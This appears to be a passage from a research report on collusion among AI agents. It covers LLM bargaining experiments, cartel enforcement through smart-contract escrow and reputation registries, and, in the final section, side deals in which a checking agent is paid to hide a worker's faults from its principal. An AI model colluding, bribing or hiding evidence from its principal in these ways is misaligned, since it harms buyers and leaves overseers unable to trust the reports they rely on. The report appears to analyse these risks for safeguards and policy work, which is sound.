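The results for points contracts come closest to the proposer's advantage in the theorem. The player that spoke first secured about 60% of the points on offer, even when the players were equally placed. On boards where only one player needed help, 39% of these contracts gave points to one side only. In one transcript, GPT-4.1 demanded 20 points from a copy of itself and settled for 18, giving nothing in return. Such demands were more successful when both players could see each other's chips and routes, which raised GPT-4.1's net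 gain as the stronger player from 5.1 points to 12.9.

The models fell well short of what the theory predicts. With a coded tile contract, the weaker player's average reward rose by 68%, while the stronger player's did not rise significantly. Both players did better than they could have alone on only 6% of the unequal boards with a coded tile contract and 10% with a points contract. None of the six models was a leading one by July 2026. Stronger models would probably bargain better, which could make the joint gains larger or more lopsided.

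Neither CT-Bench nor the Flashbots trials measured harm to anyone outside a contract. CT-Bench has only two players, both of whom can sign, and leaves collusion to future work. The Flashbots trials came closer with a version of Harvest in which only half the agents could use contracts. Those agents collected 28.6% more apples than the others, but Yan and colleagues don't say whether the others collected fewer than they would have in a game without contracts. Judging by the published totals, the excluded agents collected about 2.6 apples each, the same as in the game without contracts. Five runs are too few to confirm this, and the excluded agents could defend themselves by picking more aggressively, which a cartel's buyers cannot do.

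## Escrow and smart contracts as cartel enforcement

In the contract experiments, the experimenters' software enforced every deal. Real sellers could not count on such enforcement, because courts do not enforce illegal agreements. Cartel members have therefore had to police each other, or leave money with an intermediary who pays it out on agreed terms. *Blockchain Disables Real-World Governance* (Matsushima, 2019) explains that intermediaries are a poor solution because a dishonest one may keep the deposits, and a trustworthy one will probably refuse the job to protect its reputation. Either might also talk to the authorities.

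Escrow run by a program needs no intermediary. *The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends it for honest trade between AI agents, on the grounds that nobody can sue an agent that breaks its word. An agent that hires another to do a computation would deposit the payment in a smart contract, which releases the money when it receives cryptographic proof that the work is complete. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends smart contracts as a control, though they would suit a cartel too.

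### Deposits without an intermediary

In Matsushima's scheme, each cartel member puts a deposit into escrow on a public ledger, a shared record that many independent computers maintain. Once the members know how everyone behaved, they privately work out who owes what and sign a single instruction that divides the deposits. The deposits stay frozen unless every member signs. Those who maintain the ledger can see the deposits and payouts but not the reason for them.

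Suppose the two sellers agree that an undercutter owes its rival 5, and each deposits 6. If seller A undercuts, the instruction gives A 1 and B 11. A should sign, because it gets nothing back if it refuses. If A had deposited only 5, it would get nothing back either way and would have no reason to sign.

Requiring every signature also gives a cheat some power, since B loses its own 6 if A refuses to sign. A could threaten to leave the money frozen unless B forgives part of the debt. Matsushima answers that the members can keep trying until they agree, but this does not determine who gives way first. Matsushima also acknowledges that truthful reporting is only one of several equilibria. If every member expects the others to endorse a false account, each does best to endorse it too.

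### How large the bond must be

A bond has to meet the same condition as the penalty in a binding contract. If a seller that undercuts loses a bond of B with probability ρ, the expected loss has to exceed the gain of 4:

ρB > 4, or B > 4/ρ.

The bond must therefore exceed 4 if cheating is always detected and 8 if it is detected half the time. A bond is already in escrow, so unlike a contract penalty, its collection doesn't depend on whether the cheater can pay.

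False alarms increase the bond needed to deter undercutting. If a seller that keeps its price high still loses its bond B with probability φ, it expects 10 − φB from keeping its price high and 14 − ρB from undercutting, so the bond must exceed 4/(ρ − φ). The table shows the effect of false alarms in 10% of rounds.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Minimum bond, no false alarms | Minimum bond, 10% false alarms | Expected cost of false alarms per round |
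|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 8 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 16 | 26.7 | 2.7 |

The cartel raises each seller's profit by 4 a round, so in the last row false alarms cost each seller two-thirds of that gain. If forfeited bonds go to the rival, these losses cancel out over time, but each seller then profits from falsely accusing the other.

Tying up money in a bond is a smaller obstacle. If it costs a seller 1% a round, a bond of 8 costs 0.08 a round. The cost rises when cheating takes longer to detect. A seller that can undercut for 20 rounds before anyone notices gains 80, so the bond must exceed 80 and costs more than 0.80 a round. An unusually large order can also make undercutting worth more than the bond. Sun and colleagues warn that monitoring and penalties work badly when rare payoffs are very large, and mention a $20 million loss from an exploit of this kind.

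Spending limits restrict what an agent can deposit on its own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that principals explicitly approve high-value or irreversible transactions. This would make it harder for an agent to post a large bond without its principal's knowledge, but it would not stop a cartel that the principals welcome.

### Auctions with hidden bids

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Economists have regarded this format as resistant to bidding rings, cartels whose members agree to bid low. If the ring's chosen winner bids only the minimum price, any other member can bid slightly more and take the item cheaply. A second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, is more vulnerable. The chosen winner can bid the item's full value, so nobody gains by outbidding it, and still pay very little if the others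 bid low.

Escrow removes the first-price auction's advantage. Suppose three bidders each value an item at 100, and the seller will accept no less than 40. Competition would push the price to 100. Under Matsushima's scheme, the winner pays each of the other two bidders 20. A winner who bids 40 keeps 100 − 40 − 40 = 20, the same as each loser receives. A loser who bid 41 to take the item would end up with 19, so no bidder has a reason to raise the price. These payments depend only on who won, so hiding the bids would not protect the seller.

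If bidders value the item differently, and each knows only its own value, the ring can tie the winner's payment to its bid. For example, suppose there are two bidders, whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. Without a ring, each bids half its value. In one version of the scheme, each bids 1% of its value, and the winner pays the loser about 33 times the winning bid. A winner that values the item at 90 therefore bids 0.90, pays the loser 29.40 and keeps 59.70. The seller gets 0.90 instead of 45. The bidders in effect run their own auction and give the proceeds to the loser.

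The seller might respond by concealing the bids even after the auction, so that the winner can understate its bid and pay the others less. Matsushima shows that a ring of at least three bidders can overcome this by having each member submit a sealed statement of its bid, which the others see afterwards. A winner whose statement is not the highest pays the maximum penalty, and a loser whose statement is the highest gets nothing. Stating bids honestly is then an equilibrium, and the members expect to earn as much as they did when the bids were visible. The result assumes that every bidder belongs to the ring. In the three-bidder example, an outsider who bid 41 would win the item.

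Workers can use the same method against an employer. If a firm pays its better-performing worker 100 and the other 50, the two can agree that the winner will pay the loser 25. Each then gets 75 regardless of rank, so neither earns more by working harder. Matsushima proposes paying each worker for its own measured performance, which requires closer monitoring.

### Shared records and new competitors

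A shared ledger can help a cartel even if nobody puts money in escrow. *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts* (Cong and He, 2018) models two established sellers that see their own customers but not each other's prices or sales. In some rounds no buyers come, so a seller without customers can't tell whether its rival has undercut it. To deter cheating, it must start a price war whenever it has no customers, which sometimes punishes a rival that did nothing wrong.

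The ledger changes this if the sellers help maintain it as record-keepers. To confirm a delivery, the system contacts the record-keepers, who learn from the request alone that buyers were active. A seller that had no customers in that round knows the buyers went to its rival.

Suppose that in the two-seller example, a seller that makes no sales can't tell, without the ledger, whether its rival undercut it or no buyers came that round. If buyers come with probability λ and price wars last forever, then under Cong and He's conditions collusion requires a discount factor δ of at least 1/(2λ) without the ledger and 1/(1 + λ) with it.

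| Rounds in which buyers come | δ needed without the ledger | δ needed with the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 60% | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 50% | No δ below 1 is enough | 0.67 |

Smart contracts on the same ledger also help new sellers. In Cong and He's model, buyers avoid a newcomer because it might be a fraud. A smart contract lets the newcomer accept payment only if it delivers, and a fraud would gain nothing by making the same offer. The honest newcomer can then enter and compete. When sellers are patient enough, the ledger makes possible some outcomes that are better for buyers and some that are worse, and Cong and He do not claim that either effect always dominates. If the established sellers control the ledger, they can shut the newcomer out and still use the records to monitor each other.

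Cong and He also describe a smart contract that seizes the profit of any seller that takes customers the cartel has assigned to another. It can sustain collusion however impatient the sellers are, but Cong and He consider it easy to detect. A cartel that wants more secrecy has to give up some automation, as in Matsushima's version. The members keep the terms off the ledger, which makes the contract harder to detect, but the program can then no longer decide who cheated, so the members have to agree on that themselves.

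### Public and private ledgers

*Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts* (Schrepel, 2019) argues that ledgers have a "visibility effect" for cartel members, who can watch each other more closely, and an "opacity effect" for everyone else. Both effects depend on the type of ledger. Anyone can use a public ledger, usually under a pseudonym, while the owners of a private ledger decide who can join.

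| | Public ledger | Private ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | Anyone, though not always the purpose of a payment | Those the owners admit |
| Can members expel a cheat? | No | Yes, or restrict its access |
| Can members erase the records? | Not in practice | Yes, if they cooperate |
| Main danger to the cartel | The evidence remains | Someone keeps a copy, or the owner identifies the members |

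In one of Schrepel's examples, a private ledger automatically expels a seller whose price stays 20% below the agreed level for more than a week. But expulsion is a doubtful punishment because it leaves the cartel facing a competitor that knows its secrets and has no reason to keep prices up. Schrepel concedes that expelling a member could destabilise the agreement, and also suggests milder penalties, such as higher fees or redistributing deposits according to each member's conduct.

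Automation can break up a cartel as well as hold it together. Schrepel imagines a contract that lets members leave when another member's sales rise by more than 30%. A member that won a large customer without cheating could trigger this clause. Cartels that compensate members when demand shifts tend to last longer, but a smart contract can adjust only to changes its designers anticipated.

A public ledger can give investigators a lasting record of who paid whom and when, but pseudonyms hide cartel members' identities until a raid or confession links one of them to an account. Schrepel notes that specialist firms already help police trace cryptocurrency payments, but doubts that they can keep up with better concealment. He also expects fewer members to apply for leniency, which reduces penalties for those who confess. The cartel's high prices remain visible even if its payments are concealed.

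### Getting prices into the program

A program can reliably carry out promises about money it already holds. In Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, each player deposits money and a rule for how much to invest based on what the others invest. The program looks for investments that satisfy every rule and makes them. For a project that benefits everyone, a player can promise to match the others' average contribution, rounded down, so it never gives more than that average. Full contributions are then an equilibrium in a single round. Because the rules refer to actions, they also avoid the fragility of Tennenholtz's exact-match programs.

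Gudmundsson and Hougaard present this as good for cooperation. Their main examples are investments, where the escrowed money is the contribution the players promised. A price cartel is harder to automate because the program does not hold the sellers' prices. Someone has to supply them through a data feed, known as an oracle.

An outside reporter can make mistakes. If it judges correctly 80% of the time, it catches 80% of cheats but also accuses 20% of honest sellers, so the bond must exceed 4/(0.8 − 0.2), or about 6.7. Three independent reporters of the same quality, deciding by majority, would be right about 90% of the time and lower the minimum to about 5. But each added reporter is also a potential witness against the cartel. Cong and He describe this trade-off for ledgers in general, where consulting more record-keepers makes the record more reliable but spreads the information further.

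Even perfect data on posted prices would miss secret discounts. A seller can keep its listed price high and offer a rebate, free delivery or more time to pay, or it can make the sale off the ledger. Cong and He argue that off-ledger sales may attract few buyers because buyers would lose the protection of paying only on delivery. They accept that this argument is weaker for established sellers, whom buyers already trust. AI agents might make list prices easier to monitor by publishing them in a form that programs can read, but they could also negotiate a different discount with every buyer.

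### Operators who sell their position

Sun and colleagues show that running a commitment device also gives the operator opportunities to profit. On a blockchain, the operator that orders transactions can see what others have committed to and insert its own transaction just before or after theirs. Traders call this profit maximal extractable value. Other participants might flood the network so that a rival's commitment never arrives.

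An operator may also take bribes. Sun and colleagues give the example of two drivers at a junction who follow a random signal. A driver expects an average payoff of 4.3 under the fair signal but gets 7 when the signal favours it. It could pay the operator about 2 for a favourable signal and still do better than under the fair one. The other driver would struggle to prove that the signal was rigged, because a fair signal sometimes gives the same result.

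A seller that plans to undercut faces similar incentives. If the operator decides whether bonds are forfeit, the seller can offer it up to 4 to report no undercutting. A larger bond does not prevent this, and a seller already caught by the operator would pay up to the whole bond to avoid losing it. An operator could also threaten to falsely report a seller that kept to the agreement unless it pays. Several independent operators would be harder to bribe, but each would be another potential witness.

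### No documented case

There appears to be no documented case of a price cartel using program-run escrow or a smart contract to punish cheating. *Understanding collusion in cryptocurrencies and antitrust law* counts only a few antitrust cases about collusion in cryptocurrencies and says they had little success. One early suit concerned control of a network rather than prices. According to Competition Policy International's *Bitmain, Kraken Dodge Bitcoin Antitrust Suit*, United American, a Bitcoin mining company, accused the mining firm Bitmain, the exchange Kraken and others of scheming to control a Bitcoin network and thereby reducing the value of its tokens by $4 billion. A federal judge in Miami dismissed the suit because United American had not shown a "contract, combination, or conspiracy".

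Such cartels may exist undetected, since the payments need not reveal their purpose. Some coordination may also leave no trace on a ledger. Massarotto notes in *A Proposal to Tackle Algorithmic Collusion in Cryptocurrencies and Beyond* that cryptocurrency miners can coordinate through private channels. But many cartels may have no use for escrow, since those that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed lasted for years on average without it. Escrow would be more useful to AI agents that meet as strangers and have no long relationship to protect.

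## Persistent identity and reputation registries

A reputation record can keep an agent honest without money in escrow, but only while the record stays attached to that agent.

### What a new name has to cost

Suppose seller A undercuts its rival in the two-seller example and gains 4. Under grim trigger, A would then earn 6 in every later round instead of 10. But if A can return under a new name in the next round, and its rival trusts newcomers at once, A can go back to earning 10 or undercut again. The punishment does not deter undercutting unless the new name costs at least 4, enough to wipe out the gain.

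If names are free, established sellers can distrust newcomers for a while instead. Suppose they price low against any newcomer for its first k rounds. A cheat that returns under a new name then loses 4 in each of those rounds, so cheating doesn't pay as long as

4δ + 4δ² + … + 4δᵏ ≥ 4.

At δ = 0.9, one round of distrust lowers a cheating seller's payoff by 3.6, which is just too little to deter cheating, but two rounds lower it by 6.84, which is enough. Deterring a less patient seller, with δ = 0.6, would take three rounds, and at δ = 0.5 no finite number of rounds is enough.

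Honest newcomers bear this loss too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, prove that a large group can't avoid the loss. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round, and newcomers replace a fixed share of them. Everyone can see the full history of every name. The payoffs are the two sellers' payoffs on another scale (multiply by 4 and add 6).

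If such a group trusted newcomers except when somebody had just cheated, it would almost never trust them, because players also make mistakes and in a large group somebody makes one nearly every round. Friedman and Resnick show that the group can do at most negligibly better than making newcomers "pay their dues". For the sellers, this means the newcomer prices high while the established seller prices low, so the newcomer earns 2 and the established seller earns 14. If 10% of players leave each round, established players need to demand this in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. The average player then earns about 9.8 a round instead of 10.

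The dues are a waste among honest traders, but in a cartel they benefit the buyers, who get 15 instead of 8 while a newcomer is paying them.

An entry fee would avoid the waste, because somebody else receives the money. Friedman and Resnick object that a fee large enough to deter rich players may exclude poor ones. The fee could also keep new sellers out of a market. For the cartels that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, new competitors were a bigger threat than cheating.

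Friedman and Resnick prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once for a given market. They explain the cryptography by analogy. The applicant writes a pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name. The issuer checks that this person has not applied before, then signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the letter. The issuer knows who has a pseudonym but not which one. Anyone who trades without such a pseudonym looks like a cheat, so honest newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment until they establish a reputation.

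This would suit a cartel well because members could not escape a bad record, and even the issuer could not identify them to an investigator.

### Records for AI agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system (roughly, one chat session) a unique identifier, together with information such as its documentation, safety certificates and past incidents. The company that runs the system would issue the ID, and the agent would present it to whoever it deals with. Some details, such as the user's identity, might be visible only to the authorities.

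An ID for a single session deters little, because the user can start another session. Chan and colleagues suggest linking the IDs of related instances, but note that a user could break the link by manually copying the old conversation into a new session. The record therefore has to be tied to someone who persists across sessions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* uses the term "identity binding" for linking an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. The link need not be public, since an intermediary could hold it and reveal it only when someone needs legal redress. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) would also tie the identity to the agent's software version. Otherwise, a good record could reflect the behavior of software that the owner has since replaced.

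The largest working registry is based on *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), which proposed three shared records on the Ethereum blockchain so that agents from different organisations could find and assess each other. The contracts have been live since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026). An Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a description of its services. A Reputation Registry stores ratings. A Validation Registry is meant to store the verdicts of independent checkers, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working deployment of it by mid-May.

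Payment companies keep tighter control. Visa gives each agent it approves a unique key, and merchants check the agent's signature against Visa's registry, VentureBeat reports. Mastercard is adding signals that banks and merchants can use to see whether an agent's purchase looks unusual, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard adds AI agent trust services to Agent Pay*. Ant International, another payments company, uses its own trust rating to control how much autonomy an agent gets. In September 2026 the three companies began work on a framework for recognising agents across their networks, although each will keep its own approval process, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026).

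| Record | What it holds | Who can read it | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs (proposed) | Identifier, documentation, certificates, incidents | Parties dealing with the agent, auditors, regulators | The company running the agent, and certifiers |
| ERC-8004 Identity Registry | Owner, payment address, link to a description | Anyone | Anyone, for their own agents |
| ERC-8004 Reputation Registry | A number, two labels, optional link to evidence | Anyone | Anyone except the agent's owner and operators |
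| ERC-8004 Validation Registry (planned) | Verdicts on an agent's work | Anyone | The checker that the agent chose |
| Visa's registry | Approved agents and their keys | Merchants and their service providers | Visa |
| Mastercard's signals | Signs that a purchase is normal or suspicious | Banks and merchants | Mastercard |

The payment schemes mostly identify buying agents and show sellers little about their rivals' prices, so they would be less useful to a sellers' cartel than a public ledger would be. They are also small so far. Mastercard's chief executive described agent shopping as in its "early days", according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*.

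### Ratings that anyone can write

Xiong and colleagues collected every record in the first two ERC-8004 registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They counted about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings. Most of the agents were placeholders, and only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description that listed at least one service.

The ratings were worse, with at least 98.7% on each blockchain carrying no evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. An Ethereum version of the specification has an agent sign a permission before a client can rate it, but the contracts in use don't require that permission. Owners can't rate an agent from the account that owns it, but they can open a new account and rate it from there.

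A rating can also be almost any number, and the registry reports a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. The median cost of posting a rating was between $0.0027 and $0.055, depending on the blockchain.

Xiong and colleagues looked for fake reviewers by tracing who first funded each reviewer's account. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers shared a funder with other reviewers. Removing their ratings would leave 87% of rated agents on the Base blockchain with no ratings, compared with 16% on Ethereum. These figures may overstate fake reviewing, because a shared funder doesn't prove a shared owner. But large groups of reviewers with the same funder also reused the same scores and labels across many agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

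### How a cartel would use the record

A shared record helps most when a cartel has many members that seldom meet. Suppose twelve sellers compete for customers in pairs, drawn at random each round, and a seller punishes only those who have undercut it personally. A cheat meets the same victim again in one round out of eleven on average, so collusion requires

δ ≥ 1 / (1 + 1/11) = 11/12,

or about 0.92. If a registry tells every member about the cheating, the next partner can punish it, and the condition falls to the familiar 0.5. Agents can carry collusion in their own memory too, but a registry also warns sellers that the cheat has never met.

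To enforce their agreement, colluding agents need more history than an average rating provides. A member that prices low to punish a cheat looks just like an undercutter unless the others can see whom it was punishing. Players in Friedman and Resnick's model can look up their opponent's past and the pasts of everyone that opponent has met. A full ledger of dealings provides this history.

Given the weaknesses that Xiong and colleagues found, the ERC-8004 registry may currently serve a cartel better than the strangers it was built for. The function that averages an agent's ratings requires a list of reviewers to count. An honest buyer has little idea which reviewers are genuine, but cartel members know each other's accounts and can count only those.

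Members could also give bad ratings to a seller that undercuts, so that buyers punish it. Undercutting yields a profit of 14 instead of 10, so a bad score that immediately cost the seller 30% of its profit would leave it with 9.8, less than it would earn by not undercutting. Unlike a price war, this would not reduce the cartel's own profit, and the ratings could complain of poor service without mentioning price. But the seller could post fake praise just as easily, and sensible buyers would eventually ignore the scores, so the tactic requires a registry that buyers trust.

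Xiong and colleagues were looking for fake ratings rather than cartels, and their results don't show that sellers have used the registry to run cartels. Agents also had little to gain from running one, since the median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments.

### What happened when rivals could see more

Human markets offer better evidence that shared records can raise prices. In October 1993 the Danish competition authority decided to publish the prices individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping that builders would shop around. Until then, sellers had published list prices and given customers confidential discounts, which averaged 25% to 31% in the authority's data. The authority gathered invoice prices from 18 production sites and published them roughly every quarter.

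*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, while general inflation was 1% to 2%. Around the city of Aarhus, they rose by 20% to 25% between April and July 1994, just after the first figures came out. The variation in local firms' prices around their average fell from as much as 30% to between 2% and 4% as the largest discounts disappeared.

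Other explanations fit less well. Construction was recovering, but concrete output in 1994 was still below its 1991 level. Plants had used only about 41% of their capacity in 1987, when output was more than 50% higher. Wages were flat and cement became cheaper. The main gap in the evidence is that Albaek and colleagues had no prices for comparison from before January 1994 or from regions where the authority published nothing. Still, the authority stopped publishing in 1996, after noticing that actual prices had moved towards list prices only by rising.

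The firms' trade association probably could not have done the same job. As Albaek and colleagues point out, a firm that gives secret discounts also has a reason to misreport its prices, so rivals would not have believed the firms' own figures. The authority's figures were credible because they came from invoices. A ledger of verified payments would be credible for the same reason, and much faster than a quarterly bulletin.

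In 1996 and 1997, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sold hundreds of mobile-phone licences at once, over many rounds in which bidders could see each other's names and bids. US West wanted a rival, McLeod, to stop bidding for licence 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. It bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two Iowa licences that McLeod had been winning, and McLeod gave up on Rochester. Cramton and Schwartz (2002), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, found that only a small fraction of bidders regularly used coded or retaliatory bids. Those bidders won more than 40% of the spectrum and paid significantly less for it than other bidders. Other differences between the two groups may help explain these results, but bidders did need to know their rivals' identities to target their threats. The FCC later began concealing bidders' identities until an auction ended.

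The numbers and free-form labels in an ERC-8004 rating could carry the same kind of code. A rating of 78.378 would look odd to a person, but a program that averages ratings would process it like any other number.

The auction site eBay shows how traders can also punish each other for honest reports. Early studies that Friedman and Resnick cite found that negative comments lowered a seller's prices, at least for some products. Sellers therefore worked hard to avoid them. After a mix-up, one seller gave a buyer a refund larger than the purchase price and asked the buyer not to leave a negative comment. Sellers could also retaliate by leaving negative ratings for buyers. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010) found that a buyer who left a negative comment had about a 40% chance of getting one back. eBay's founder had to urge users to report bad experiences. In 2008 the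 company stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers.

A seller that retaliates in this way protects its own record but harms future buyers. A cartel could threaten the same retaliation against any customer or member that reports it.

### Features that favour honest traders

A registry that recorded whether sellers delivered what they promised, but not individual prices, would keep most of its value to honest traders, because a buyer choosing a seller mainly wants to know whether it delivers. It would also hide secret discounts from a cartel, which wants to know what each seller charged and to whom. Publishing prices late is a weaker safeguard, because the Danish figures were typically three months old.

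Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a real transaction, such as a completed payment. This would make fake ratings more expensive, and a cartel that wanted to smear a rival would first have to buy from it. But on a public ledger, a link to the payment can also reveal the amount, which would make the registry a reliable record of discounts. Proof of payment that hides the amount would still give buyers most of the benefit.

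Their proposal to give each label a fixed meaning and range has fewer drawbacks. It is meant to let buyers compare scores, but it would also leave less room for coded messages. One-way ratings help too, because sellers are less able to retaliate against a buyer with no public score.

Binding agents to real people or companies deters honest traders much less than colluders, if investigators can find out who is behind a name. A seller that has done nothing wrong loses some privacy, while a cartel member risks prosecution. Certificates are a less reliable way to separate honest traders from dishonest ones. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites evidence that websites with a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were less trustworthy than those without one, apparently because untrustworthy sites had more use for the certificate.

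An identity that its owner can sell helps neither customers nor a cartel. ERC-8004 identities are transferable tokens, so a cheater could sell an identity just before the cheating damaged its reputation, or buy a reputable one in order to cheat.

Newcomers are the hardest case because buyers need protection from frauds with new names but also need new sellers to keep prices down. Long distrust or a high fee would discourage honest new sellers as well as frauds. Limiting how much a buyer risks with an unknown seller is less harmful, because the newcomer can start selling at once. Friedman and Resnick found that such slow starts waste more than dues do, but their model has no third party. If the established sellers are a cartel, buyers would probably accept some waste to get a seller willing to charge the low price.

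## Side deals against the agent's own principal

The commitment devices that hold a cartel together can also secure a deal in which agents take money from their own principal rather than from outsiders. Agents are most tempted to make such a deal when one checks another's work, because the checker may learn something that the other would pay to keep quiet. Economists studying firms worked out how these deals form and what it costs to prevent them.

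### The supervisor's report

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985), an early version of a 1986 article, describes a firm with a principal, a supervisor and a worker, whom Tirole calls the agent. The principal can't see how carefully the worker does the job, so it relies on the supervisor's reports. In one example, a production engineer inspects a sample of a worker's output and counts the faulty pieces. The engineer can leave faults out of the report but can't invent any, because the worker would demand proof.

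If the supervisor is honest, the principal can pay it a fixed wage, which gives it no reason to lie, and pay the worker less when the report lists more faults. But a side contract lets the worker pay the supervisor to report no faults, and the supervisor loses nothing by agreeing because its wage is fixed. In the example, the principal sees only the delivery and the report, so every report lists no faults, the worker stops trying, and the principal would do better without a supervisor. A supervisor can still be useful if the principal also observes some result that depends on the worker's care, such as customers' complaints, and ties the supervisor's pay to it.

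### The price of honesty

In that example, the supervisor receives the full value of the bribe. *Collusion and the Theory of Organizations* (Tirole, 1992) allows for bribes that lose part of their value in the transfer. The loss might be a fee for moving money secretly, or it might arise because a favour is worth less to the supervisor than what the worker gives up to provide it.

Suppose a firm pays a contractor's agent 300 for each job. One job in four turns out to be easy, and the firm would pay only 200 for it if it knew. The firm's supervising agent can prove when a job was easy. Hiding the proof is worth 100 to the contractor's agent, so it would pay the supervisor up to 100 to stay silent. If a share k of the payment's value reaches the supervisor, the supervisor can gain up to 100 × k by staying silent, so the firm has to offer it at least that much for the proof. This minimum is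 30 when k is 0.3 and 95 when k is 0.95.

For each easy job the supervisor reports, the firm saves 100 minus the reward. In the table, the firm also pays an assumed 5 per job for supervision, whether or not the job is easy.

| k | Reward for reporting an easy job | What the firm keeps of the 100 | Average gain per job, after the cost of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 20.00 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 70 | 12.50 |
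| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 5 | −3.75 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | −5.00 |

Supervision stops being worth its cost when k reaches 0.8. If an AI agent could do the checking more cheaply, for 1 per job, the limit would rise to 0.96, but at k = 1 even free supervision would gain the firm nothing.

A better commitment device acts like a higher k. Without one, the worker might not pay once the clean report is in. If the supervisor thinks the worker will keep its word 30% of the time, a promise of 100 is worth only 30 to it. If the worker instead puts the money in a smart contract that releases it automatically when the clean report appears, and fees take 5%, the same promise is worth 95. The firm's average gain of 12.50 per job then becomes a loss of 3.75, even if the worker never pays a bribe, because the firm has to outbid the bribe the worker could now credibly offer.

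Paying for honesty is still cheaper than tolerating the side deal, as long as k is below 1 and the firm has a supervisor anyway. Martimort and Verdier (2003), in *The Agency Cost of Internal Collusion and Schumpeterian Growth*, derive the same condition for firms in general: the supervisor's reward must be at least k times what the worker gains from hiding the evidence.

The firm can also reduce what there is to hide. If it pays 260 for every job that the supervisor doesn't report as easy, silence is worth only 60, though the contractor may then refuse some difficult jobs. In Martimort and Verdier's model, firms similarly respond to a higher k by cutting the production that gives managers something to conceal. Tirole thinks this helps explain bureaucracy, since a supervisor bound by fixed rules has little discretion to sell. An AI checker with a rigid checklist would also have less to sell,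 but it would miss problems that aren't on the checklist.

Tirole notes that hidden payments do no harm when the supervisor is willing to bear all the risk. In the contractor example, the supervisor could pay the firm a fee of 20 per job in advance and receive 100 for each easy job it reports. Its average reward of 25 would cover the fee and the 5 it spends on checking. The firm would then gain 20 per job even at k = 1, as much as with an honest supervisor. An auditing company that runs thousands of checks could accept these terms, but an agent with no money could not pay the fee in advance.

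### Deals that enforce themselves

The smart contract enforces the side deal from outside. Without outside enforcement, the two agents have to rely on their future dealings to enforce the deal, as the sellers do under grim trigger. Martimort and Verdier show that in that case k equals the discount factor δ.

In this model, the supervisor hides the evidence first and the worker pays afterwards. If the worker fails to pay, the supervisor reports everything from then on. Let δ be 0.9, and suppose for now that every job is easy. A worker that pays 90 keeps 10 from every job, which is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 in total. A worker that refuses to pay keeps 100 once and nothing later. The worker is therefore willing to pay up to 90, and the firm must offer the supervisor at least 90 to prevent the deal.

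When only one job in four is easy, the worker has less future business to protect. The most it would pay falls to about 69, which leaves the firm an average gain of about 2.70 per job. Supervision would thus be worthwhile against a self-enforcing side deal, but not against one enforced by a smart contract.

Separating the two agents weakens a self-enforcing deal further. If the firm has an even chance of giving the supervisor a different worker after each job, δ falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and the price of honesty falls from 69 to about 17. Martimort and Verdier find the same effect in fast-growing economies, where new firms replace old ones sooner, so colluders have less time together. Tirole suggests that this is why organisations move managers between posts and hire outside consultants, even though newcomers know less about the work. Idowu and colleagues similarly recommend rotating AI agents'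 partners, model versions and overseers.

Rotation does little against a deal with outside enforcement. A smart contract pays the supervisor even if the supervisor never works with that worker again. A registry could have a similar effect by showing future supervisors which workers failed to pay, although the colluders would have to disguise what the record meant.

### Contracts that make bribery harder

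Firms can also design contracts that make a bribe difficult to promise. Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, study an architect who draws up a plan and a builder who carries it out. The builder can judge the plan, but the principal sees only whether the project succeeds. If the principal asks the builder to report a careless architect, the architect can pay the builder to say nothing.

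Baliga and Sjöström often recommend paying only one of the two agents, for success, and letting that agent hire the other. If the builder is in charge, it has a reason to demand a good plan because its pay depends on the result. When the two can collude, the right form of delegation does at least as well as any scheme based on public reports. A firm could similarly pay one agent for working software and leave it to find and pay a designer, but the payment has to be large enough that the lead agent doesn't skimp on the design.

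They also show that secrecy can make bribes harder to enforce. If nobody can verify what the supervisor reported, the worker can't tell whether it got what it paid for, and a smart contract can't check either. But in the contractor example, the worker would find out as soon as the firm paid 200 instead of 300. Secret reports also create a risk that the principal could persuade the supervisor to send a false report that cuts the worker's pay.

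Laffont and Martimort (1998) find in *Collusion and Delegation* that collusion does no harm in a centralised firm if nothing limits communication with the principal, although it may do harm otherwise. In their model, the colluders don't know each other's costs, which makes it hard for them to agree on a deal. AI agents would have less trouble agreeing if they could verify each other's private information using the conditional devices that DiGiovanni and Clifton describe.

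### What could serve as a bribe

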